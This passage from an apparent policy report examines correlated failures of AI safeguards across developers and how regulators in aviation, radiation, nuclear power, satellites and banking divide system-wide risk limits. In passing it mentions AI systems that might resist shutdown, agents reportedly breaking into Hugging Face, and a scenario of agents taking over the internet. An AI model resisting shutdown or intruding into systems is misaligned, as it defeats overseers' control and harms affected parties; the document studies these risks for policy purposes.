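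### One rule for every bank

Regulators can push an industry towards one method without intending to. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, did this before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank needed $80 of capital to make a $1,000 business loan, $40 to make a $1,000 mortgage loan, and only $16 to hold $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by mortgages. Banks in many countries bought these securities, so the losses spread around the world when American borrowers began to default.

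The Basel rules had been reasonable in the 1980s, when mortgages went to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many mortgage securities contained subprime loans, but the rules still treated them as safe, and changing the rules required agreement among many countries. Romano notes that banks held more of these securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which weren't subject to Basel. This suggests the rules mattered, although Romano accepts that banks might have copied one another anyway.

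An AI law could repeat the mistake if it treated one test or safeguard as proof that a developer had been careful enough. Every developer would then have a reason to use it and little reason to pay for anything else, even after new models had made it obsolete. Romano thinks a simple limit on how much a bank borrows would have been less dangerous, because it doesn't favour any particular asset. Similarly, an AI regulator could specify how safe a model must be and leave the method to the developer.

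Forcing developers to use different safety methods would be hard to defend. Romano points out that regulators would struggle to justify a policy that made individual banks more likely to fail, even if it made the system safer. Regulators would find it at least as hard to explain telling an AI developer to use its second-best safeguard.

Romano instead proposes keeping the common standard but letting countries depart from it, if other countries review the change and keep checking that it doesn't increase global risk. Regulators can also cooperate without identical rules, as securities regulators already do. For AI, a regulator might let a developer replace a standard safeguard if the developer can show that the replacement is at least as good. The reviewers would need enough expertise to tell a real alternative from an excuse to do less.

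### What can developers recover by retraining?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when developers can share their data and still get models that fail separately. They consider models that answer yes or no, and ask how likely it is that all of them get the same case wrong. That probability measures the risk for a stack of filters, where a dangerous request gets through only if every filter misses it, but not the risk when a single developer's failure is enough for a catastrophe.

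Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that a model starts from. Training again on the same data can then give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for most datasets, the chance that all k models are wrong about a case is at most:

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that a single training run gets the case wrong, and it must be below one half. The other quantity, ρ, limits how often the answer changes when developers use new data but keep the same random numbers. If q is 10% and ρ is 0.01%, then for at least 99% of datasets, the chance that five models are all wrong is at most about 0.04%. Making ρ this small can take an enormous amount of data. With only a few models, training each on its own data usually takes less data in total.

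Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, and retraining can't fix those. Suppose one example in 1,000 shows a certain kind of attack. A random dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, and then every filter that developers train on it may miss the attack. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data will help.

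A shared base model causes a similar problem. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of being flawed. A filter built on a flawed base misses a certain attack half the time, and a filter built on a sound base never misses it. Each filter then has a 5% chance of missing the attack. If five filters have separately trained bases, they all miss it about once in 3 million cases. If they share a base, they all miss it about once in 320. Cohen and colleagues conclude that repeating only the later stages of training generally can't repair a blind spot in the base.

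There is also a theoretical case for accepting less accurate models. Two models each trained on half the data can be less likely to both be wrong than one model trained on all of it and used for both jobs. The proof assumes that a perfect model is available in principle, and nobody has shown that the result holds for frontier safeguards. But it suggests that a developer who wants a truly different safeguard should change the data and the base model, rather than just retrain the same system.

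### Sharing most things and keeping one different

Developers could share their findings but not their implementations. For example, a developer that discovers a new attack could tell the others how it works and let each build its own defence. Everyone would learn of the danger, and a mistake in one company's code wouldn't automatically appear in the others'. However, each developer would have to repeat some of the same work, and the defences may still have common flaws, as Knight and Leveson found with student programmers.

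Developers could also share the best method and each add an independent safeguard. Suppose they share the fully dependent method from the first table, which leaves each developer with a 1% risk, and each developer's own safeguard misses the danger one time in five, independently of the others. Each developer's risk then falls to 0.2%. The chance of at least one failure falls to 0.67% and the chance of two or more to 0.26%. Both are lower than with the original separate methods, even though the added safeguards are mediocre.

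If developers with separate methods also added such a safeguard, the same trade-off would remain at a lower level of risk. Their chance of two or more failures would be about 0.016%, but their chance of at least one would be 2%, three times as high as with the shared method.

It is hard to tell whether a safeguard is independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that similar AI models used to write, defend and test software may all miss the same defects. Buying the safeguard from another company doesn't guarantee independence, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how the models behave. Developers should check whether the safeguard catches failures that the main method misses. An outside evaluator should meet the same standard.

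Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, it would help to have a training method ready to make this less likely. A reserve method has little effect on everyday performance, because nobody has to use it yet. But developers would have to keep it up to date, and they could switch to it only if they noticed the problem in time.

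### How well has built-in diversity worked?

Engineers have long built important systems in more than one way. In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have automatically shut down a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open. Operators shut it down by hand within about half a minute. Their manual command also reached a second coil in each breaker, which worked differently from the one that had failed. American regulators then required automatic shutdown signals at many plants to use the second coil too. In 1984, they also began to require backup equipment that differed from the main shutdown system.

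The first Ariane 5 rocket shows how shared software can make a backup fail along with the main unit. The rocket had two navigation units, one a backup for the other, and both ran the same software. In June 1996, a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the units shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch.

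Diversity can also create problems. The Space Shuttle had four main computers with identical software and a fifth with a separately written backup program. The backup never had to take over in flight, so it's hard to say how much safety it added. But a timing error between the backup and the main computers delayed the first launch, in April 1981, by two days.

Boeing originally planned to have separate teams write the flight-control software for its 777 airliner. It dropped the idea because the teams needed so many clarifications of the requirements that their work was no longer really independent. Instead, it ran one program on three different types of processor. This design protects against a faulty chip but not against a mistake in the program.

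These cases are too few to measure how much diversity helps, but they suggest that a simple backup of a different kind is more likely to help than a second attempt at the same complicated job. For an AI developer, that might mean using the best shared training method and also limiting what a model can do without human approval, instead of relying on another AI model to judge whether the first one is safe.

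## How have other regulators divided a system-wide limit among operators?

Regulators in other fields have had to decide how much of an overall risk any one aircraft part, power plant, satellite company or bank may cause. Aviation and radiation regulators fixed a total and divided it, and both schemes have lasted for decades. Satellite regulators also fixed a total but still can't agree how to enforce it. American nuclear regulators considered a limit for each site but chose one for each reactor. Bank regulators compare banks with each other without setting a total.

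### Aircraft: an assumed 100 ways to crash

When British regulators drew up a safety standard for Concorde in the 1960s, they estimated the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, with roughly 10% of such accidents caused by the aircraft's own systems. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how they then divided that limit.

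The total had to cover every catastrophic failure condition, meaning any failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. Adding up the probabilities of all of them turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

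The figure of 100 failure conditions was an assumption. An aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended risk, and its manufacturer could still show that every one complied.

As with AI developers, the sum of the probabilities is an upper limit on the total probability, however the failures overlap. But each probability can be wrong. A catastrophe usually takes several failures, and multiplying their probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to look separately for shared causes, such as a maintenance error on two systems or a burst tyre that damages both. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

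A limit on each known danger also gives little protection when a manufacturer misjudges how severe a failure would be. Boeing rated a fault in a flight-control system on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, so the strictest limit didn't apply. The system relied on a single sensor at a time, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under them and its other rules have proved acceptably safe in service. The number 100 is therefore still used because of the accident record, not because anyone showed it was right.

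The FAA's scheme divides risk within an aircraft, not between manufacturers. The agency wants catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one on any airliner, but it checks each aircraft type separately.

### Radiation: a limit for the person exposed

Most countries base their radiation rules on *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), from an independent body of experts. It recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all planned sources together, such as nuclear plants, hospitals and factories. The limit excludes a person's own medical treatment and natural background radiation, which in most places exceeds 1 millisievert a year. It therefore applies to what human activity adds to the natural background, and one operator can't count another's emissions as part of that background.

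Each source also has a lower limit of its own, called a dose constraint. For the disposal of radioactive waste, the ICRP recommends at most 0.3 millisieverts a year. Britain applies the same figure to any new source, and 0.5 millisieverts to a whole site, even if several companies operate there.

The ICRP doesn't assume a fixed number of sources. Three sources at 0.3 millisieverts would give the same person 0.9, which leaves a little room for smaller ones. A fourth would bring the dose to 1.2, above the limit, so the regulator would have to refuse it or tighten the constraints on the others. In practice, someone who lives beside one plant usually receives very little from a distant one, so the regulator can identify the most exposed people and add up their doses from the few sources that matter.

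This is probably the most successful of the five schemes, largely because radiation doses are easy to add, so regulators can work out how much of a known allowance a new source uses up. They can measure what a plant discharges, calculate the dose to its neighbours before it opens, and check the result with instruments afterwards.

The limit protects each person rather than the population, so more people can receive a permitted dose as plants open in new places. An earlier ICRP consultation draft explains that the dose limit covers all sources within a class of exposure, but "in normal situations only". It therefore doesn't limit the total risk from accidents, the kind of risk that matters most for frontier AI.

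### Nuclear accidents: why the limit moved from the site to the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate safety goals for reactor accidents. For people who live near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. A similar goal applies to cancer.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) originally proposed to apply its numerical goals to each site. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, some commenters objected that a site with several reactors would then face tighter requirements than a site with one. The Commission didn't want to disadvantage such sites, so it applied the goals to each reactor instead. If three independent reactors each just meet the goal, someone who lives beside them can face about three times the risk of someone who lives beside one.

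After that decision, no rule gave anyone a reason to estimate a site's total risk, although 35 American sites had two or three working reactors when the NRC wrote its account. In 1983, the Commission also dropped a plan to consider severe accidents at such sites because it expected little safety benefit. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) criticizes the risk assessments behind most of the NRC's risk-based decisions for largely ignoring accidents at several reactors at once.

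The same paper extends the argument to modular plants, which use several small reactors instead of one large one. If each small reactor gets the full allowance of a large one, a company can raise the permitted total by dividing its plant into more reactors. A limit on each AI model would have the same weakness, since a developer could release five specialised models instead of one general model.

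One older NRC rule treated connected reactors as a group. If an accident at one reactor could affect the safety of another, the company had to plan the empty zone around the site as if all the connected reactors released radiation at once. If the reactors were independent, the company could plan for each one separately.

In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* (2021) concludes from the accident that reactors and fuel stores on one site can affect each other, and that simultaneous accidents can overwhelm the equipment and people the site shares. An emergency plan adequate for any one reactor may not be adequate for three. The IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic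 Safety Assessment* (2023) describes a method regulators can use to study such accidents.

NRC staff have also studied the whole-site risk of one American plant with two nearly identical reactors. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, describe how they estimated accidents that damage both. They took each sequence of failures that could damage one reactor and asked how likely the other was to suffer the same fate. In simplified form:

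frequency of damage to both = frequency of damage to one × s × (c + q − cq)

Here s is how often the initial event, such as a power cut, strikes both reactors, as a fraction of how often it strikes one. The coupling factor, c, is the chance that a failure at one reactor also happens at the other through a shared cause, and q is the chance that the other reactor suffers damage anyway once the event has struck.

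Suppose regional power cuts always affect both reactors, and each cut has a one in 10,000 chance of damaging any given reactor. Suppose also that these cuts damage a given reactor once in a million years on average. Without coupling, they would damage both reactors in the same cut once in 10 billion years. With a coupling factor of 0.2, this would happen about once in 5 million years, or 2,000 times as often. The coupling factor works much like β in the beta-factor model.

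Cooper and Kuritzky used 0.2 for most shared causes and 1 for very large groups of similar parts. They chose these cautious values because engineers have few records of failures that affected several reactors. They also assumed that if an earthquake broke a part in one reactor, it would break the same part in the other. Otherwise, they found the two reactors only loosely connected, except in certain fires. The operators at both reactors had the same training and procedures, which specialists generally think does more good than harm.

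Adding the two reactors' risks overstates how often an accident happens. In informal calculations, NRC staff found that an accident at two reactors had less than twice the health effects of an accident at one. If that is right, adding the risks is also a cautious way to estimate the harm to health. The calculations doubled the radioactive material released, so they wouldn't account for an accident that gets worse because emergency crews are busy at the other reactor.

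### Satellites: dividing by three and a half

The satellite scheme is the closest parallel to the problem of five AI developers, because the operators are competing companies that can jointly cause a harm none would cause alone. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a household dish can point at it permanently. Constellations such as Starlink move across the sky and use some of the same frequencies, so they can interfere with that dish. Ten constellations together may cause harmful interference even if one alone would not.

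In 2000, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, set limits on the total interference from all constellations, then worked out a limit for each. The ITU's *Protection of geostationary fixed-satellite service and geostationary broadcasting-satellite service networks* (2023), known as Resolution 76, states that the division assumed an effective number of at most 3.5 systems. The number is "effective" because a constellation that often transmits from near the line between a dish and its satellite interferes more than one that avoids that line.

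The ITU set each constellation's limit for everyday interference by dividing the total permitted power by about 3.5. For rare peaks, it divided the permitted time instead, since two constellations seldom peak at the same moment. In one frequency band, all constellations together may exceed a high interference level at a 60-centimetre dish for 0.03% of the time, or about two and a half hours a year, and each constellation may do so for about 45 minutes.

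If seven similar constellations each used their full allowance for peaks, the total would be about twice the limit. Resolution 76 requires the governments responsible for them to bring the total down quickly and share the allowance fairly. It doesn't define "fairly" or specify which company has to cut back first.

Governments are supposed to meet regularly to calculate the total. But Resolution 76 restricts these meetings to organisational matters until the ITU adopts a suitable method for the calculation, preferably by 30 July 2027. That would be 27 years after the ITU set the limits. The ITU (2002) has already published ways to estimate the total, but it still wants a method that models the constellations accurately enough to judge whether they comply.

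Companies may also be able to claim more than one share. Resolution 76 notes that some constellations use several regulatory filings, sometimes submitted by different countries, and warns against misapplying the limits for single systems. If each filing received a full allowance, a company could double its share by using a second filing.

In April 2026, the United States stopped applying the limits within its own territory, both for single constellations and for all of them together. The FCC, the American communications regulator, replaced them in its order *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) with limits on how much each constellation may degrade a geostationary service. For instance, a constellation may reduce the data that a modern link carries by at most 3% on average, and make a link unavailable for at most an additional 0.1% of the time.

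The FCC argued that the old limits were based on theoretical designs from the 1990s and protected geostationary satellites far too much. The limits effectively restricted a company to one satellite when serving an area on a given frequency, when it could have used eight. Industry estimates cited by the FCC suggest the new rules could raise capacity by 100% to 700% without more satellites, and the FCC estimates that the benefits could be well over $2 billion.

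The FCC also refused to set a new limit on total interference. It said that nobody had shown a need for one, that calculations of the total tended to combine worst-case assumptions, and that keeping new companies out because of interference that might never happen would harm competition. Several satellite companies wanted such a limit, but none proposed a figure or submitted a study to support one. The FCC added that countries had failed for more than 25 years to agree on how to divide the old limit.

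These are good reasons for waiting when the harm is a weaker television signal. Five constellations that each used their full 0.1% could in theory make a link unavailable for an additional 0.5% of the time, though the FCC expects the real figure to be lower because constellations also have to avoid interfering with each other. If the FCC is wrong, customers will complain and it can set a limit then, but a regulator can't safely wait for the evidence when the harm is an engineered pandemic.

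### Banks: the same expected loss for each

Since the 2008 crisis, the largest banks have had to hold extra capital, called a surcharge, because their failure would do so much damage. The Basel Committee (2019), which sets international banking standards, measures a bank's importance by the harm its failure would cause, not by how likely it is to fail.

The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) explains how the American central bank turned that into a rule. (A GSIB is a global systemically important bank.) The expected loss from a bank is the damage its failure would do to the financial system times the probability that it fails. The surcharge should make this about the same for a giant bank as for a reference bank, one that is large but not large enough to need a surcharge:

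damage from giant × its chance of failure = damage from reference × its chance of failure

If a giant's failure would do twice as much damage, it has to be half as likely to fail. To find how much capital that takes, the Federal Reserve looked at the profits and losses of the 50 largest American bank companies from 1987 to 2014. In its fitted curve, each additional percentage point of capital cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion, about 37%. The surcharge, as a percentage of the bank's assets weighted by risk, is therefore:

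surcharge = 2.18 × ln(damage from giant ÷ damage from reference)

A bank whose failure would do twice as much damage as the reference bank's needs about 1.5 percentage points more capital. On one of the Federal Reserve's two scales, JPMorgan Chase scored 857 and the reference bank 100, so JPMorgan had to be 8.57 times less likely to fail. The formula gives it a surcharge of about 4.7%. (In the final rule, surcharges rise in steps.)

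The result depends on the choice of reference bank. The Federal Reserve also considered using a bank with $50 billion in assets, which would score about 37 and give JPMorgan a surcharge of about 6.9%. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that every available method is highly sensitive to its assumptions. For example, it assumes that the damage from a bank's failure rises in proportion to the bank's score, but thinks damage probably rises faster, in which case the surcharges are too low. In *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, Jiron, Passmore and Werman propose better ways to estimate the damage and the probability of failure, and to choose the reference bank.

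This rule limits the expected loss each bank may cause, but not the total for the system. Eight giant banks that each meet it produce eight times the reference bank's expected loss. If a ninth bank becomes a giant, it has to hold more capital, but the other eight don't have to reduce their own expected losses to compensate. The formula also doesn't account for how likely the banks are to fail together.

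The Federal Reserve's other scale mostly measures each bank's share of worldwide activity, so if every bank doubled its lending and trading, no bank's score would change. The scale on which JPMorgan scored 857 uses fixed numbers, so growth does raise the scores. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, published by an association of large banks, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) object that surcharges have risen because the economy grew, not because the banks became more important to the system.

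The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes to adjust the fixed numbers each year for economic growth and inflation. It also proposes annual averages for some measures, because banks can lower their surcharges by temporarily shrinking certain activities at year-end. AI developers could similarly behave unusually well around a fixed inspection date.

### Can anyone calculate one bank's share of the risk?

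Economists have tried to measure a bank's part in a crisis more directly, using market prices. Adrian and Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, which builds on value at risk, the loss that an investor should exceed only in, say, the worst 1% of months. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in trouble. The bank's contribution is the difference between that and the figure for when the bank is in its usual state:

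ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk with the bank in trouble − system's value at risk with the bank in its usual state

If the system's value at risk is $100 billion when a bank is in its usual state and $160 billion when the bank is in trouble, the bank's ΔCoVaR is $60 billion. CoVaR can identify small banks that are risky as a group. If a giant bank split into ten identical banks that always got into trouble together, each would have the same CoVaR as the giant, although a rule based on size might exempt all ten.

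But the measure doesn't establish that the bank causes the system's losses. In the earlier example of five AI developers that rely on one doubtful test, a failure at one raises the estimated risk at each of the others from 1% to 8.3%. Every developer would look like a large contributor, even though the cause is the test they share. The contributions also don't add up to the total risk, so a regulator can't use them directly to divide a limit.

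SRISK, which Brownlees and Engle developed, estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a severe market crash:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − L)

Here k is the share of its assets that a bank should hold as capital, often 8%, and L is the fraction of its market value that it would lose in the crash. If a bank has $900 billion of debt and $100 billion of equity, and would lose half its market value, its SRISK is 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.5, or $26 billion. Unlike ΔCoVaR values, the shortfalls of different banks can be added to estimate how much capital the whole system would lack.

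Critics doubt that either measure is reliable enough to regulate with. Danielsson and colleagues found that the estimates are too imprecise to show which banks create the most systemic risk. Benoit and colleagues showed that a bank's ΔCoVaR tends to rise and fall with its own value at risk, so over time it may add little to what a supervisor could learn from value at risk alone. Löffler and Raupach found cases in which a bank's measured contribution to systemic risk falls when the bank takes more risk. A bank that had to pay according to such a measure might then save money by making the system more dangerous.

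Surcharges instead depend on scores for things like size and links to other banks, which are crude but easier to check.

### The five schemes compared

| Scheme | Total limit | Rule of division | Assumed number | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | One catastrophe per 10 million flight hours, for each aircraft type | Equal shares | 100 failure conditions | The total can rise unnoticed until accidents reveal it |
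| Radiation | 1 millisievert a year for each member of the public | A lower limit for each source, often 0.3 | None fixed, but three fit at 0.3 | The regulator adds up the doses and tightens limits or refuses a new source |
| American reactor accidents | None for the site | The same goal for every reactor | None | The site's risk grows with each reactor |
| Satellite interference | A limit on interference from all constellations | Roughly the total divided by the number of systems | 3.5 effective systems | Governments must reduce the total, but have no agreed way to share the cuts |
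| Large banks | None | The same expected loss for each bank | None | The total grows with each new giant |

### Which conditions does AI meet?

To divide a limit, a regulator has to know how many shares to create. Frontier AI developers are fairly easy to count, and much easier than the ways an aircraft can fail, because training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few developers can do it. The count becomes unreliable once a developer publishes a model's weights, since thousands of people can then modify the model and remove its safeguards. The regulator would also have to give each company one share, however many models or subsidiaries it has, to avoid the problem with satellite filings and small reactors.

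Risk is much harder to measure in AI. Radiation regulators can calculate a dose, and aircraft engineers know how often many parts fail, but nobody can measure a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe in a comparable way. The banking rule would have the same problem if applied to AI, even though it needs only the ratio of the damage two banks would cause. A regulator could decide that a developer whose models could do four times as much damage should be four times less likely to fail. The Federal Reserve could estimate how much safer a bank becomes with each additional point of capital, but no such estimate exists for AI safeguards.

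Dividing a limit also requires an authority with power over every operator. A national radiation regulator has that power over sources within its borders. The EU, California and New York can each impose duties on developers that do business there, but no authority can set and enforce a shared limit on both American and Chinese developers. The ITU shows that countries can agree on a total without such an authority, but that the agreement achieves little if they don't settle who must cut back. Its rules let a country accept more interference on its own territory, which is reasonable because the interference mostly stays there. But a country that accepted more risk of an engineered pandemic would also be exposing everyone else to it.

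Regulators also need to be able to correct a bad division. Aviation regulators could use an arbitrary figure of 100 because accidents would have revealed it if the figure were far too low, and a satellite company can reduce its power the day after it exceeds a limit. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. If a regulator learned from a catastrophe that the shares were too large, it would be too late to prevent the harm.

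## What system-wide targets have been proposed for AI, and could they work?

Some researchers want society to decide how much risk it will accept from AI as a whole. In 2026, company leaders, their employees and the White House also backed measures that would apply to every leading developer, but these deal with speed, testing and oversight and do not set a limit on total risk. Dividing such a limit among developers would be easy, but estimating the risk and reaching developers who stay outside the scheme would be much harder.

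### How much risk will society accept?

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, start from something close to a system-wide target. They define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Eventually, the tolerance should specify both probability and severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain amount of economic damage. Until researchers can estimate severity well, a regulator could describe a scenario in words and set a maximum probability for it. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

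The 10% figure only illustrates the format, but the total risk it allows depends on whom the limit covers. If it covers all language models together, it is a system-wide target. If each of five developers applies it to its own models and their failures are independent, the total risk can reach 41%. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers set and publish their own tolerances until regulators act. That would make the companies' choices easier to criticise, but it would also replace a single limit for society with a separate one for each company.

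The next step is to turn the tolerance into quantities that a developer can measure. One indicator tracks what a model can do, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks, and another tracks how well the safeguards work. For instance, experts might judge which task a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. Once a model reaches that level, its safeguards must reach a matching level, or development stops. Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the three quantities (tolerance, ability and safeguards) determine the third. Under a system-wide target, the tolerance would be the developer's share of the total, so a smaller share would require weaker models or stronger safeguards. The calculation would still leave out simultaneous failures of several companies' models, because no company can estimate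 them by testing only its own models.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research across the industry. They argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. The statement doesn't specify how much to slow down or what level of risk would justify it.

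Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Amodei was worried partly by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and wrote that a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei wanted every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to it. This is the right response if whatever caused the break-in is also present at other developers, just as Enron's collapse was a reason to look again at other companies' accounts.

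In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the government could block both public releases and a company's internal training or use of a model. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen that period.

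*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes two ways Amodei had considered to control the pace of frontier AI development. One was to cap the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and the other was to block models that cross a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security. Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. On the day Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards are shown to work. Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders specified no role for government or means of enforcement.

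These measures could lower the total risk a good deal. In Gan's model of competing companies, a common rule on speed sharply reduced the risk of catastrophe. But a capability threshold still applies to one model at a time, so the total risk would generally keep growing with the number of developers. An agency that reviewed every frontier model could at least add up the risks, and it could use its power to stop a training run if the total was too high.

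A waiting period slows the arrival of risk, so its value depends on what developers do with the time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks the work would take many years, and that the US therefore needs an agreement with China because Chinese developers aren't that far behind.

Lifland's group also estimated how long Amodei's proposals would delay AI progress. If every improvement from January 2027 on had to wait 60 to 90 days, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and the automation of nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Keeping it throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland likes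 waiting periods but would make them longer, and would rather cap computing power than rely on judgements about whether a model is safe enough.

Others are harsher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little isn't enough. Häggström supposes that once AI starts improving itself, it would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's standards are far too low even if other companies copy them, so the industry would be racing towards both superintelligence and an inadequate standard of safety.

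A numerical target would make this disagreement clearer. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Some of his critics may disagree with him about how well the measures would work, and others about how much risk is acceptable, but it is hard to tell these disagreements apart when nobody names a figure.

### The White House accord

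On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from five leading developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team that checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of this.

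The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

All four layers concern one company at a time. A company could have excellent controls, confirmed by its auditor, without anyone assessing how its risk combines with the others'. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to compare incidents and look for shared flaws, but the meetings could also lead all five developers to adopt the same flawed method.

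Two weeks before the accord, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leading company most, which is a good reason to have someone else design it.

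### Dividing 0.1% a year among five developers

Suppose a regulator decides that the chance of one kind of catastrophe, from all developers together, must be no more than 0.1% a year. It has five developers to regulate and gives each an equal share:

0.1% ÷ 5 = 0.02% a year

The combined risk cannot exceed the sum of the developers' individual risks, however their failures are connected. Even if the regulator learned that the failures were independent, it could raise each developer's limit only to about 0.02001%.

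If the regulator learned that all five developers always failed together, it could allow each one the full 0.1% risk, and the total would still be 0.1%. But this would be dangerous, because if the regulator were wrong and the failures were independent, the total would be about 0.5%, five times the target.

With twelve developers, each share falls to 0.0083%. The regulator could divide the total again whenever a company enters, which would require existing developers to become safer each time. Or it could create twelve shares at the beginning and hold seven in reserve. The combined risk from five developers would then be limited to about 0.042% instead of 0.1%, which is stricter than necessary for now, but the limits wouldn't have to change when another company enters. Reserving shares seems better, because a developer can't quickly halve the risk of a model that the public already uses.

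Neither method works if a developer stays outside the scheme. If a sixth developer runs a 1% risk, the total is at least 1%, or ten times the target, even if the other five reduce their risk to zero.

The period also matters because yearly risk adds up. A limit of 0.1% a year allows about a 1% chance of the harm over a decade and almost 5% over 50 years. A government might accept that risk for an expensive cyberattack but not for human extinction, so it would need a separate target for each kind of harm.

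### Charging more for shared methods

Equal shares keep the chance of at least one failure below the target, but they don't distinguish between five separate failures and one failure that hits all five developers. If several failures at once do much more damage, the regulator could add a surcharge for risk from shared methods.

The size of the surcharge follows from how much worse joint failures are. Take the earlier assumption that damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure does 1 unit of damage and five do 25. Split among five developers, those 25 units come to 5 each. A developer's shared risk should therefore count five times as much as its own:

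own risk + 5 × shared risk ≤ 0.02%

For example, if 10% of a developer's risk comes from a method that all five developers use and that fails for all of them at once, the developer's total risk can be at most 0.0143%. Of that, 0.0129% is its own risk and 0.0014% is shared risk, which counts five times, as 0.0071%.

| Part of the risk that is shared | Limit for each developer | At least one fails | All five fail | All five fail without the surcharge |
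|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.1% | almost never | almost never |
| 10% | 0.0143% | 0.066% | 0.0014% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 0.0067% | 0.02% | 0.0033% | 0.01% |
| All | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.02% |

The expected damage is the same in every row because developers that share more safeguards have to meet a lower risk limit. A developer can keep a higher limit by adding a safeguard the others don't use or by making the shared ones more reliable.

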